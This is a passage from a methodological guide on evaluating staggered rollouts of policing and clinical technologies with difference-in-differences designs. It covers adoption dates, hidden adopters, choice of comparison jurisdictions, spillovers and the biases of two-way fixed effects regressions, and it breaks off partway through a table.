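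When adoption dates can't be randomised, it still helps to plan the study as if they had been. Lu, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials to Evaluate Health Policies and Interventions*, recommend writing down the ideal trial beside the feasible study, item by item, before analysing anything. Their example is the lotteries that American states ran in 2021 to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. Because prizes varied, Lu and colleagues count a state as an adopter only if it offered at least $100,000. They leave out the week of the announcement and measure the effect over the next three weeks.

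The exercise can also show in advance that a study is too small. Lu and colleagues used the formula for a randomised trial to estimate the chance of detecting a plausible effect of the lotteries. It was 78% with every Midwestern state, 61% with only four well-matched states as comparisons, and 38% with only the states that held a lottery. These figures are approximate because the study was not randomised, but an evaluator who learns beforehand that the chance is 38% can look for more data or an outcome that fluctuates less.

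### What the contract should secure

The buyer has most leverage before it signs. The stroke and cardiac arrest trials suggest what to ask for:

| Term | Why it matters | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| An activation date for each site, with output withheld until then | Gives an exact start and a clean baseline | Houston |
| Usage logs for each site | Separates a tool that failed from one that staff ignored | Houston counted active users weekly |
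| Access to logs and outcomes for outside evaluators | Keeps the supplier from choosing what the public sees | In the randomised Korean trial, an outside firm does the analysis |
| Outcomes named in advance | Stops anyone from picking the most flattering result later | The Korean trial was on a public registry a month before it began |
| A log of versions, settings and outages | Tells the evaluator what each site actually had | |

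The randomised Korean trial is also worth copying because its software calculated scores at every hospital from the start but hid them from clinicians until their hospital's turn. The researchers can therefore compare patients who triggered an alert with earlier patients who would have triggered one. These patients make up about a tenth of all admissions, and including the rest would dilute the result. A police force could do the same with a program that ranks places by risk. This is harder with visible cameras, which may deter thieves before anyone looks at the data.

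VUNO hosts that trial's database, although its staff are not allowed to see patient outcomes or which patients had the software until the researchers have finalised the data. A public body would do better to hold the outcome data itself. It should also make sure that it keeps its rights to logs after the contract ends, since the evaluation may well start after a cancellation.

### Which date counts as adoption

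A system has at least three start dates: when the buyer signs, when technicians install it, and when staff first act on its output. These can be months apart. In England's heart-scan programme, the median time from funding to first use was 4.7 months. Installation can also come well before the use that a study evaluates. *CATalyze-AI*, a study of a stroke program, starts its "after" period in November 2023, when specialists at the main centre began to see predictions from the smaller hospitals, although the program was already installed and returning predictions at every centre.

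An error in the recorded adoption date matters more in one direction than in the other. For example, suppose a city has 100 thefts a month until it begins using a system on 1 July 2023 and 90 a month afterwards, while comparison cities stay at 100.

| Recorded start | Baseline year | Estimate for 2023 | Estimate for 2024 | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023, six months early | 2022: 100 | −5 | −10 | −10 |
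| January 2024, six months late | 2023: 95 | none | −5 | −5 |

If the analysis uses the early date, the first year mixes six months without the system and six with it, but later estimates are correct. If it uses the late date, the baseline already contains part of the effect, so every later estimate is half of what it should be. When the records leave the date uncertain, it is safest to take the baseline from before the earliest plausible date, leave out the uncertain months, and start counting at first use.

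Staff also need time to learn a system. The Houston researchers treated the two weeks after each start as part of the "before" period, which pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. In the Gothenburg stroke study, Karlsson and colleagues separated a learning period from the established use that followed. Either approach works if the evaluator sets the learning period before seeing the results. Someone who sets it afterwards can hide a poor first year by counting it as learning.

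In a randomised rollout, the main analysis should use the start date assigned by lottery, even if some sites start late. A city that postpones because of a crime wave has in effect chosen its own date, so using that date would bring back the selection that the lottery removed. Sites may also follow their assignment only partly. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025) uses a trial in which a lottery decided when each of 11 hospitals would make palliative care a default order. The care patients received could differ from the default, so the effect of the default had to be distinguished from the effect of the care.

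### Finding out who has the system

For police technology in the United States, evaluators have no complete public list of adopters with dates. They usually have to combine several sources:

| Source | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's records | Activation dates and usage | The supplier decides what to release |
| Public-records requests | Contracts, invoices, cancellation letters | Slow, and a signed contract is no proof of use |
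| Surveys of agencies | Wide coverage, including systems bought without publicity | Non-response, and respondents who misremember dates |
| Police radio | Signs of actual use, day by day | Works only where the public can listen |

Police radio traffic is a new source of evidence on which departments use a product. Trujillo, Perhala and colleagues (2026), in *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis*, recorded more than 14 million police transmissions in 34 American cities between July 2025 and July 2026 and transcribed them automatically. As one test, they marked each day on which an officer or dispatcher mentioned ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection product. Three cities with active contracts (Detroit, San Francisco and Philadelphia) stood out clearly from three without one (Chicago, Los Angeles and Saint Paul), despite a few stray mentions in the second group. Many departments do not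 report that they use the product, so researchers have often had to file records requests to find out.

Trujillo and colleagues tested the method in only six cities and present it as a demonstration. In principle, a tool's start date would be the first day of regular mentions on police radio. But some departments encrypted their radio during the study and volunteers' receivers went offline, so a lack of mentions may only reflect missing recordings. The method also works only if the tool has a distinctive name. An officer who says "I've got a hit on a plate" may be talking about any of several plate readers, or about a check a colleague ran by hand.

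### Hidden adopters

Missing adopters do not just shrink the sample. They end up in the comparison group. Suppose a system cuts thefts by 10%, and a fifth of the cities that the evaluator counts as non-adopters quietly start using an equivalent one at the same time:

| Cities | Thefts before | Thefts after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded adopters | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Comparison cities without a system (80%) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
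| Comparison cities with a hidden system (20%) | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Comparison group as a whole | 100 | 98 | −2 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −8 |

The study reports a fall of about 8%. In general, the estimate equals the true effect on recorded adopters minus the hidden share times the effect on hidden adopters. If hidden adopters benefit much more than recorded ones, the estimate can have the wrong sign. For example, with a 2% fall among recorded adopters and a 15% fall among the hidden fifth, the estimate is −2 + 3, an apparent increase of 1%. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, prove more generally that when an analyst misclassifies some units, the effect on those units never enters the estimate with a positive weight.

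The estimate also shrinks when some recorded adopters never switched the system on. If a tenth of them didn't, the adopters' average fall is 9, and with the hidden fifth as well the estimate drops to 7. Plotting earlier trends will not expose either problem, since all the cities may have moved in parallel until the systems arrived. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) points out that the analyst does not recover the true effect on adopters even when the recorded groups satisfy parallel trends.

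Hidden adopters bias the estimate if they start using their systems during the study or if their systems' effects are still growing. Those that adopted years before the study and have a steady effect would stay at 90 thefts, leaving the estimate at −10. If the evaluator cannot check every comparison city, it is worth investigating a random sample thoroughly. If a fifth of the sample started during the study, dividing the estimate of −8 by 0.8 recovers −10, provided that the hidden systems work as well as the known ones.

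### Partial coverage, updates and cancellations

Recording only that a city "adopted" a system is often too coarse, because the city may install gunshot microphones in a few districts or plate readers on only its main roads. If the covered districts have 30% of a city's shootings and the system cuts shootings there by 10%, the citywide fall is 3%, which few studies could detect. Where the outcome is available by district, the district is the better unit. Otherwise the evaluator needs a minimum level of use that counts as adoption, like the $100,000 prize. For example, a police force might count as an adopter only if it had at least ten working cameras and sent their alerts to patrol cars.

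Software also changes after adoption. A city that started in 2023 and one that starts in 2026 may use quite different programs under the same product name, so a difference between cohorts may come from the cities, the version, or what late starters learned from early ones. Settings matter even when the version is the same. Both Korean studies used version 1.3.2 of DeepCARS, but the three-hospital study set the alert threshold at 90 everywhere, while the randomised trial set each hospital's threshold to match the number of alerts its staff already handled.

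The buyer can ask the supplier to freeze the version during the evaluation. This gives a clear answer, but the product may be obsolete by the time the report appears. For a subscription, it usually makes more sense to evaluate the product together with its updates, since the city pays for both, and to log the date of each update so that the analyst can look for a change at that point.

Running a new trial for every update is rarely feasible. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) show how to use an old trial to bound a new version's effect. Suppose the new version would have made the same prediction as the old one for 90% of the trial's patients, that 92% of those patients survived, and that doctors trust both versions equally. Anywhere from none to all of the other 10% could survive with the new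 version, so overall survival would be between 82.8% and 92.8%. Now suppose the old version was wrong about that 10% and the new one is right, and that 80% of them survived with the old one. If a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, at least 80% of them would survive with the new version, and the range narrows to between 90.8% and 92.8%.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a prediction does not alter the fact it predicts. This assumption is reasonable for diagnosis, since the software's output doesn't change whether a patient has pneumonia. Predictive policing violates the assumption, because a patrol that follows the forecast may prevent the predicted burglary.

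Dropping jurisdictions that switch a system off from the data can overstate its benefit, because they often cancel after disappointing results. Suppose ten cities adopt a system, thefts fall by 10 a month in six of them and don't change in the other four, and those four cancel. The average effect of adopting was 6 fewer thefts a month per city, but an analyst who keeps only the six current users will report 10. Analysts usually avoid this by counting every city as an adopter from its first use onwards, which gives the effect of having started, and reporting the effect during months of actual use separately. An end date can also provide a second test. If the system was holding thefts down, they should rise again after it is switched off, unless the effect lasts beyond that point or the city cancelled because theft was already falling.

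### Agencies missing from the crime data

An adoption record is useful only for jurisdictions whose outcomes are also recorded. Gaps in the FBI's crime data can be mistaken for effects of adoption. If an agency with 100 thefts a month fails to report for three months, its annual total is 900 instead of 1,200, an apparent fall of 25%. An analyst who has only annual totals needs to know how many months each one covers.

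Missing data does the most harm when adoption causes it. A police force that buys an analytics platform may replace its records system at the same time and stop sending complete figures while staff learn the new system. The evaluator should compare the share of missing months among adopters and comparison agencies, before and after adoption. If the share jumps only among adopters, their dispatch records or insurers' theft claims may replace the missing figures. If neither source can, the evaluator should exclude those months for both groups.

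## Choosing jurisdictions to compare with

An accurate record of adoption dates also shows which jurisdictions had no system at each date. Any of these could serve as a comparison, but many would be poor ones. Unless a lottery sets the order of adoption, jurisdictions decide for themselves, and the evaluator has to find out why some bought the system and others didn't.

### Which reasons for buying matter

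A constant difference in crime between the adopter and the comparison jurisdictions cancels out in the subtraction, but a difference in trend does not. Suppose the adopter is a fast-growing suburb where, without the system, monthly thefts would rise by 5 over the year while they stay level in the comparison jurisdictions. A system that prevents 5 thefts a month would then seem to have no effect.

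A difference between adopters and the rest therefore matters if it predicts how the outcome would have changed without the system. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, prove a precise version of this. They start from the information on which jurisdictions base their decision, which they call ω, and allow any rule for turning that information into a decision. Parallel trends holds under every such rule if and only if

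E[ΔY(0) | ω] = E[ΔY(0)]

The condition means that knowing ω does not help predict how the outcome would have changed without the system. This form of the condition suits public purchasing because council minutes and grant applications often show what a city considered but rarely how much weight it gave each item.

| What the decision depends on | Parallel trends holds if | Example |
|---|---|---|
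| Lasting traits | The trait does not affect how crime changes | A council that has long favoured new technology |
| Recent crime | Departures from the average persist in full, on average | A purchase after a spike in theft |
| Expected benefit | The expected benefit is unrelated to how crime would otherwise change | A city with few main roads, which a handful of cameras can cover |
| Anything, including knowledge of the future | Crime would change by the same amount everywhere | A city that buys because it foresees a rise in theft |

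The condition in the last row almost never holds, so an evaluator who cannot rule out any of the possible reasons for buying the system has no basis for assuming parallel trends.

Jurisdictions in the same rollout usually adopt for different reasons. Ghanem and colleagues cite a survey of American governors about expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The governors mentioned their budgets, their residents' health and the improvements they expected. Cities' reasons for police purchases are probably just as varied. It can help to estimate the effect separately for cities that bought for a reason unlikely to bias the comparison, such as an old contract expiring.

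### Buying after a bad month

In policing, the most worrying reason for adopting a system is a recent spike in crime. Suppose a city that usually has 100 thefts a month has 130 in one month, buys a system, and returns to 100. Thefts have fallen by 23%, but the system may have had no effect. An unusually high figure is partly bad luck, which is unlikely to recur, so the next figure tends to be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A comparison group does not necessarily remove the error. If the comparison cities had 100 thefts a month throughout, the difference-in-differences estimate is still −30 − 0 = −30 thefts a month.

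The size of the error depends on how long spikes last. In a simple model that Ghanem and colleagues use, a jurisdiction's distance from the average shrinks to a fraction ρ of its size from one period to the next, apart from new shocks that nobody can predict. If jurisdictions decide only on what they know before adoption, the bias is

(ρ − 1) × (adopters' level before adoption − comparisons' level before adoption)

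The gap in the example is 30. If the spike vanishes at once, ρ is 0 and the bias is −30. If half of it persists, the bias is −15, and if all of it persists, there is no bias.

This is a good reason to choose comparison jurisdictions with similar levels before adoption, even though parallel trends does not require it. With a gap of 2 instead of 30, the bias cannot exceed 2 for any ρ between 0 and 1. Ghanem and colleagues show this with National Supported Work, an American job-training scheme that was also evaluated in a randomised experiment. A difference-in-differences estimate that ignored people's characteristics was far from the experimental result, and the large initial gap between participants and the comparison group made the estimate very sensitive to ρ. Adjusting for characteristics narrowed the gap and reduced the error.

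Matching on the month before adoption can make a useless system look harmful. Suppose adopters always have about 130 thefts a month and most non-adopters have about 100. Non-adopters with 130 thefts in the month before adoption will mostly be cities having an unusually bad month. Their thefts then fall back to about 100 while the adopters stay at 130, so the system seems to add 30 thefts a month. Matching on an average over two or three years avoids most of this problem. A longer baseline also helps in the original example. Eleven months of 100 thefts and one of 130 average 102.5, so the spurious fall shrinks from 23% to about 2%.

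Regression to the mean can also make a system look most effective where crime was worst. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), which summarizes plate-reader research by Mourtgos and Adams, reports that vehicle theft fell mainly in the jurisdictions with the heaviest theft before the cameras arrived. Flock Safety, which sells the cameras, concludes that they appear to help most where the problem is worst. That may be true, but theft would also have fallen most in those places if many of them had bought cameras when theft was at a temporary peak.

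### Packages and grants

A spike in theft may also prompt a city to do several things at once. In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams note that arrests for vehicle theft began to rise in the last months before the cameras' recorded activation date, and that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against vehicle theft. New York's neighbourhood policing programme deliberately combined several changes. According to *Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City* (Antonelli and Beck, 2020), the police department restructured its precincts, hired community officers and gave patrol officers time away from emergency calls.

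A comparison with places that did none of this gives the effect of the whole package. That is the right figure for a city planning to copy all of it, but it overstates or understates what one part would do. To separate the parts, the evaluator needs jurisdictions that adopted only some of them:

| Invented cities | Change in thefts a month |
|---|---|
| Cameras and a new auto-theft unit | −12 |
| New unit only | −8 |
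| Neither | −3 |

The unit and cameras together prevent 9 thefts a month and the unit alone prevents 5, so adding cameras to a unit prevents another 4. Cameras without a unit might prevent more than 4, if the two prevent some of the same thefts, or fewer, if cameras don't help without detectives to follow up.

Bogotá's government planned for this problem in a 2016 experiment. It randomly assigned some streets to receive extra police patrols, some to receive better municipal services such as lighting and rubbish collection, and some to receive both. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) estimates that reported crime fell by 13% with the patrols alone and 18% with the services alone, though either figure could be due to chance. On streets that received both, it fell by 57%. The two might reinforce each other, but the 57% estimate is based on only 75 streets,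 which happened to have more crime to begin with, and it is not statistically significant without an adjustment for such differences.

Grants can cause similar problems. The money often pays for staff as well as software, and a funder that favours the places with the highest recent crime tends to pick places where crime was likely to fall even without the grant, through regression to the mean. But places that applied and lost can be useful comparisons, because they at least wanted the money too. They are most useful if the funder turned them down only because it ran out of money. If it rejected weak applications, the winners may be better-run departments that would have improved faster anyway.

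*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) contrasts two studies of Empowerment Zones, an American programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. Busso and colleagues compared the zones with areas whose applications had qualified but lost, and found a significant fall in poverty. Neumark and Kolko compared them with areas less than 1,000 feet outside the zones and found no significant effect. Both findings could be right if the zones also helped the areas just outside them.

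### Never-treated or not-yet-treated

Later adopters are appealing comparisons because they wanted the system too. They are most credible when their start dates depended on administrative factors, such as the budget cycle or how quickly technicians could install the equipment.

Later adopters are less credible comparisons when something, such as a rise in crime, prompted them to buy the system. Suppose a useless system goes live in one city in 2023, and thefts stay at 100 a month. A second city has 100 thefts a month in 2022 and 2023, rises to 130 in 2024, and buys the system in January 2025 as a result. The second city is still not-yet-treated in 2024, so an analyst who uses it as the comparison will estimate an effect of 0 − 30 = −30 thefts a month for that year. One precaution is to drop later adopters from the comparison group a year or so before they start using the system.

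Comparisons with later adopters also become impossible once every jurisdiction has adopted. New York began neighbourhood policing in two of its 76 precincts in May 2015, and by October 2018 every precinct had adopted it. A comparison between precincts could therefore not measure the effect after five years, and near the end of the rollout it would depend on the few precincts that had not yet adopted. Antonelli and Beck instead used monthly data from 2006 onwards to forecast what each precinct would have recorded without the reform. They found fewer discretionary arrests in some parts of the city and little effect on crime. Their method needs no comparison group, but it assumes that, without the reform, each month's figure would have continued to depend on the previous month's in the same way. If the city had told officers in those years to stop arresting people for possessing marijuana, the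 forecast would not have accounted for the change, and the resulting fall in arrests could have been wrongly attributed to the reform.

Never-treated jurisdictions remain available for comparison throughout the study. They work best when there are many of them, they resemble the adopters, and they abstained for a reason unrelated to crime, such as a council's privacy objections. When a technology is already common, the remaining non-adopters may be unusual. For example, Koper, Nichols and colleagues (2019), in *The rapid diffusion of license plate readers in US law enforcement agencies*, surveyed American agencies with at least 100 officers and found that at least two-thirds already used plate readers. If an evaluator studies one company's cameras and counts every other force as never-treated, the comparison group will also include many users of rival products.

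Estimating the effect separately with each comparison group is usually worthwhile. In the invented rollout that introduced staggered adoption, thefts fell by 3 in 2023 both among the cities that adopted in 2024 and among those that never did, so the choice of group didn't change the estimate. If the two estimates had differed, the evaluator would have needed to find out why before pooling the groups.

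### Adjusting for earlier characteristics

Even a carefully chosen comparison group may have a different mix of places. Suppose that, without any system, thefts would fall by 10 a month in large cities and by 2 in small ones:

| | Large cities | Small cities | Average change without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 80% | 20% | −8.4 |
| Non-adopters | 20% | 80% | −3.6 |

A system with no effect would appear to prevent 4.8 thefts a month. We can correct this by comparing large cities with large ones and small cities with small ones, then averaging the two results, weighting each by its share of adopters. This replaces the parallel trends assumption with a weaker one, that trends are parallel among jurisdictions with the same characteristics. It works only if every kind of adopter has a counterpart among the non-adopters. If every large city has adopted the system, no adjustment can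 show what would have happened in large cities without it.

The characteristics used for comparison should be measured before adoption, because the system may affect their later values. Suppose plate readers double the number of arrests, and thefts fall by 10 a month as a result. An analyst who controls for arrests will compare these cities with non-adopters where arrests also doubled, perhaps because they hired more detectives. If thefts also fell by 10 a month there, the analyst will wrongly estimate that the plate readers had no effect on theft.

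Economists call a variable a "bad control" if adopting the system can change it, and they usually advise leaving it out. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, argue that leaving it out can also mislead. For example, the number of police officers probably affects the trend in crime, and a city may pay for its software by leaving police posts vacant. An analyst who leaves out staffing assumes that it never affected the trend.

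Adjusting for staffing in the year before adoption is often enough. Roughly, this works if cities with the same staffing that year would also have had similar staffing later without the system. If that is doubtful, Caetano and colleagues propose treating staffing as an outcome, estimating what it would have been in adopting cities without the system, and adjusting for that estimate. They applied their methods to job loss, which tends to push workers into lower-ranked occupations. Their estimates of lost earnings were about 30% smaller than estimates that either ignored occupation or controlled for the occupation each worker ended up in.

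### Counts or percentages

The estimate may still depend on the scale. Suppose these are the only two cities in a study:

| Thefts a month | Before | After | Change in number | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting city | 200 | 160 | −40 | −20% |
| Comparison city | 100 | 80 | −20 | −20% |
| Estimated effect | | | −20 | 0 |

Whether the system prevented 20 thefts a month or none depends on what would have happened in the adopting city without it. If thefts fell everywhere because new cars have better locks, the fall was probably proportional, and the system had no effect. If thefts would have fallen by the same number in each city, because the police in each had broken up a gang that stole 20 cars a month, the system prevented the other 20. Percentages are usually the better scale for comparing places of very different size, because most causes of crime act on each resident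 or each car.

The choice of scale also affects which reasons for buying a system bias the estimate. Ghanem and colleagues take the scale of the outcome as given. If large cities are more likely to buy and crime falls by the same percentage everywhere, selection by size doesn't bias an estimate in percentages, but it does bias one in counts.

Using thefts per 100,000 residents resolves the difference between counts and percentages only if population explains why the cities started at different levels. If the adopting city has twice as many residents, both cities start from the same rate and fall by the same amount, so the estimated effect is zero. If their populations are equal, the results from rates differ from those from percentages just as the results from counts do. Percentages also cause problems in small towns, where a drop from two thefts to one is a 50% fall and a rise from zero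 has no defined percentage. Adding the towns' thefts together before calculating the change avoids this.

The best protection is a comparison city that also started at about 200. If it had fallen to 160, both scales would have shown no effect. If no such city exists, the evaluator should choose one scale before seeing the results and also report the other.

### When neighbours are affected

Nearby jurisdictions often make good comparisons because they share an economy and a climate. But the system may change their crime too, which is called a spillover. The estimate then becomes the effect on adopters minus the average spillover on the comparison group, as Butts shows. If adopters' crime falls by 10 and everyone in the comparison group is a neighbour:

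| What happens next door | Adopters | Neighbours | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| A shared network helps the police there too | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Thieves move there | −10 | +4 | −14 |

The system does more good in the second case than in the first, but its estimated benefit is smaller. In the third case it does less good than in the first, but its estimated benefit is larger. If only half of the comparison group were neighbours, the errors would be half as large, and the estimates for the second and third cases would be −8 and −12.

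Even a correct estimate of the effect on adopters can overstate the benefit to the whole region. Suppose some thieves move from adopting jurisdictions to neighbouring ones. If adopters have 100 fewer thefts a month and their neighbours have 80 more, the region has only 20 fewer.

Adopters may also affect one another. For example, 7 of the 10 prevented thefts might result from a city's own cameras and 3 from alerts shared by other adopters. A state measuring its programme's effect on adopters needs to count all 10, but a city that already receives its neighbours' alerts needs to know what its own cameras would add.

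LoJack, a hidden device that helps police recover stolen cars, can raise or lower theft of cars that don't have it. In Mexico, new cars of certain Ford models carried it in some states but not in others. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, but that for every 100 thefts prevented, 18 more happened to the same models in states without the device. Comparing the protected cars with an equal number of those unprotected cars would give an estimate of 118 thefts prevented, when the net figure was 82.

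*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, an American study of the same device, LoJack, describes the opposite effect. Thieves could not tell which cars carried it, so it could protect other people's cars too. Auto theft fell sharply in central cities where LoJack was available and more modestly in the rest of the state. Fixed cameras that thieves can see and avoid seem closer to the Mexican case, although they could help a whole city if thieves don't know which roads have them.

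### Separating the neighbours

The simplest way to handle spillovers is to drop every jurisdiction within a certain distance of an adopter from the comparison group. Butts shows that this recovers the full effect on adopters if spillovers stop at that distance and the jurisdictions beyond it satisfy parallel trends. The analyst does not need to know how spillovers fade with distance. In a staggered rollout, a city that has not yet adopted has to leave the comparison group as soon as a jurisdiction within that distance adopts.

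However, dropping the neighbours discards useful information, so Butts recommends estimating the spillover on them separately, in rings such as 0–20, 20–40 and 40–60 miles. A single wide ring can hide how the spillover changes with distance. In one of his simulated examples, the average spillover within 60 miles is about 0.6, but it is 1 or more in the first 15 miles and zero beyond 40.

The evaluator has to choose how far a jurisdiction must be from an adopter to serve as a comparison. If the distance is too short, affected neighbours remain in the comparison group. If it is too long, few jurisdictions are left, and they may follow different trends. Distance may also be the wrong measure. Police forces that share plate-reader data can search one another's cameras from anywhere in the country, so it may make more sense to exclude forces in the same network. If nearly every force belongs to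 that network, there may be no unaffected group left.

An evaluator can instead treat a city and its suburbs as a single region, so that a theft that moves from one to the other leaves the total unchanged. The percentage effect is then smaller. If a city and its neighbour each have 100 thefts a month, and the system removes 10 from the city but adds 4 next door, the region's total falls by 3%, from 200 to 194. A study might well fail to detect a change that small, but it is the figure that matters to a state government.

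### Displacement in Bogotá

The Bogotá experiment had enough streets to detect fairly small spillovers. It covered 1,919 street segments (stretches between two intersections) with moderate to high crime. A lottery assigned 756 of them to extra patrols, and for eight months officers spent 77 more minutes a day on each, on top of the usual 92 minutes. The city has location data for crime on all of its 136,984 segments, so Blattman and colleagues could also track nearby streets outside the experiment.

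The researchers divided the untreated streets by distance from a treated one: up to 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and beyond 500 metres. Crime differed significantly only in the nearest band, so they used all the streets beyond 250 metres as the comparison group. But streets in the dense centre are close to a treated street in almost any random draw, so the comparison streets were mostly in quieter districts. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each street by how likely it was to land in its group, but their estimates still became less precise.

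On the treated streets, patrols and services together prevented about 100 reported crimes over the eight months, which could be due to chance. On nearby streets, crime seems to have risen by perhaps one or two incidents per hundred streets, too few to notice locally. But there were tens of thousands of such streets, and the best estimate for the whole city is an increase of about 800 crimes, or 2%. The 90% confidence interval includes zero, so this is weak evidence that the programme increased crime, but much stronger evidence against a large benefit. In the published version, also called *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman and colleagues rule out a total reduction of more than 2%.

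Property crime accounts for the increase. Blattman and colleagues estimate that the whole city had 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones. Neither change is statistically significant, but the difference between them is. They suggest that a thief who sees a patrol can go elsewhere, while someone about to hit a person in anger may calm down. The extra patrols also did not increase arrests, so thieves remained free to move. A plate reader that leads to arrests might therefore displace less crime than a patrol.

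These results contradict the usual view among criminologists that concentrating police on high-crime places also helps the streets around them. Much of the evidence for that view comes from American studies, which tend to look only one or two blocks away, and the median study has fewer than 30 high-crime places in each group. Few could have detected an increase spread as thinly as Bogotá's. Blattman and colleagues cite a review of 102 interventions that found signs of benefits to nearby areas in about a quarter and of harm in another quarter. They also cite a trial of police checkpoints in India in which drunk drivers took other routes.

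## How the standard regression can mislead

Until recently, nearly everyone who studied a staggered rollout estimated the effect with a single regression covering all jurisdictions and periods. Even when the analyst has chosen a comparison group carefully, the estimate can be misleading because some of the comparisons in that regression are between jurisdictions just getting the system and jurisdictions that already have it.

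### The regression

The two-way fixed effects regression is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the outcome in jurisdiction i in period t. The constant αᵢ captures the jurisdiction's lasting level of crime, and λₜ captures whatever raises or lowers crime everywhere in that period. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the jurisdiction has adopted the system by period t and 0 otherwise. The software chooses αᵢ, λₜ and β to minimize the sum of the squared errors, εᵢₜ, and the analyst reports β as the system's effect.

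With one adopter, one comparison city and two periods, β is exactly the difference-in-differences. For the two cities used earlier to introduce the method, it would be −7. The regression can also be run on any number of places and dates and always produces one number, which helps to explain its popularity. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, found that 20% of the empirical articles published in a leading economics journal between 2010 and 2012 used the regression.

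Because β is a single number, the model allows only one effect for all adopters and periods. If a system's effect grows over time, thefts among early adopters keep falling while their indicator stays at 1, and the model has no term for that. The period constant absorbs part of the fall, as if thefts were falling everywhere. Cities that adopt in that period are then compared with a general decline that didn't happen, which makes the system look less effective there than it is. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call comparisons with places that have already adopted "forbidden comparisons".

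### A rollout that prevents thefts and an estimate of +2

Here are thefts per 100,000 residents in two invented groups of cities of equal size. Without the system, thefts would have risen by 5 per period in both groups, so the parallel trends assumption holds exactly.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters (from period 2), recorded | 100 | 103 | 100 |
| Early adopters, without the system | 100 | 105 | 110 |
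| Late adopters (from period 3), recorded | 80 | 85 | 88 |
| Late adopters, without the system | 80 | 85 | 90 |

The true effects are −2 and −10 for the early adopters and −2 for the late adopters, an average of −4.67. The regression returns +2, an increase in thefts. In this design, β is the plain average of two difference-in-differences:

| Comparison | Change in the group that adopts | Change in the other group | Estimate |
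|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 1 to 2, early against late adopters | +3 | +5 | −2 |
| Periods 2 to 3, late against early adopters | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| Average | | | +2 |

The comparison over periods 1 to 2 is sound because the late adopters did not have the system yet. Over periods 2 to 3, the late adopters are compared with the early adopters, whose thefts fell only because their system's effect grew from −2 to −10. The estimate of +6 is the late adopters' true effect minus that change: −2 − (−8) = 6. A larger reduction in the early adopters' thefts in period 3 would therefore make the system look worse in the regression.

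No other method could recover the −4.67 from these two groups. By period 3 every city has the system, so no city remains to show what thefts would have been without it. The parallel trends assumption identifies only the early adopters' effect in period 2. The regression still produces an overall figure, and its output gives no sign that most of the effects behind that figure have no valid comparison.

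The error can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose the effect fades, perhaps because officers tire of the alerts, from −10 in a group's first period to −2 in its second. The three true effects are then −10, −2 and −10, which average −7.3. The regression gives −14, a larger effect than any that occurred. Borusyak and colleagues found a bias of this kind in an influential study of American tax rebates. Households did most of their extra spending soon after the money arrived, and the study's regression gave heavy weight to the first week and negative weight to some later ones. By one measure, the original analysis implied that households spend 16% to 23% of a rebate within a quarter, while the corrected figure is 8% to 11%.

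### Where the weights come from

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that, under parallel trends, β is always a weighted sum of the true effects, one for each adopting group in each period that it has the system. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative. The analyst can find them by running the regression's two sets of constants on the adoption indicator itself. With groups of equal size, the prediction for a group in a given period is

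the group's share of periods with the system + the share of groups that have it in that period − the overall share

The weight is proportional to the actual indicator, 1, minus this prediction. In the example, the overall share is one half, since groups have the system in three of the six group-periods:

| | Prediction | 1 − prediction | Weight | True effect | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
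| Early adopters, period 2 | 2/3 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Early adopters, period 3 | 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6 | −1/6 | −1/2 | −10 | +5 |
| Late adopters, period 3 | 1/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | | 1/3 | 1 | | +2 |

The negative weight arises because the prediction for the early adopters in period 3 is above 1, although the indicator can only be 0 or 1. A straight-line model extrapolates too far for groups that have had the system for most of the study, in periods when most other groups have it too. Negative weights therefore fall mainly on the later years of the earliest adopters. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) gives the example of a study of countries that abolished primary school fees. In the analysis of primary enrolment, 44 of the 50 country-years with negative weight belong to the first five countries to abolish fees.

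The later years after adoption often matter most to a buyer, because they show what a system does once staff know how to use it.

### Adding cities that never adopt

If we add a third group of the same size that never adopts and has 60, 65 and 70 thefts, the regression estimates an effect of −2. This has the right sign but is less than half the size of the true average effect.

Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, explains such results by proving that β is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two stretches of time. Here there are four:

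| Comparison | Arithmetic | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters against never-adopters | (101.5 − 100) − (67.5 − 60) | −6 | 1/3 |
| Late adopters against never-adopters | (88 − 82.5) − (70 − 62.5) | −2 | 1/3 |
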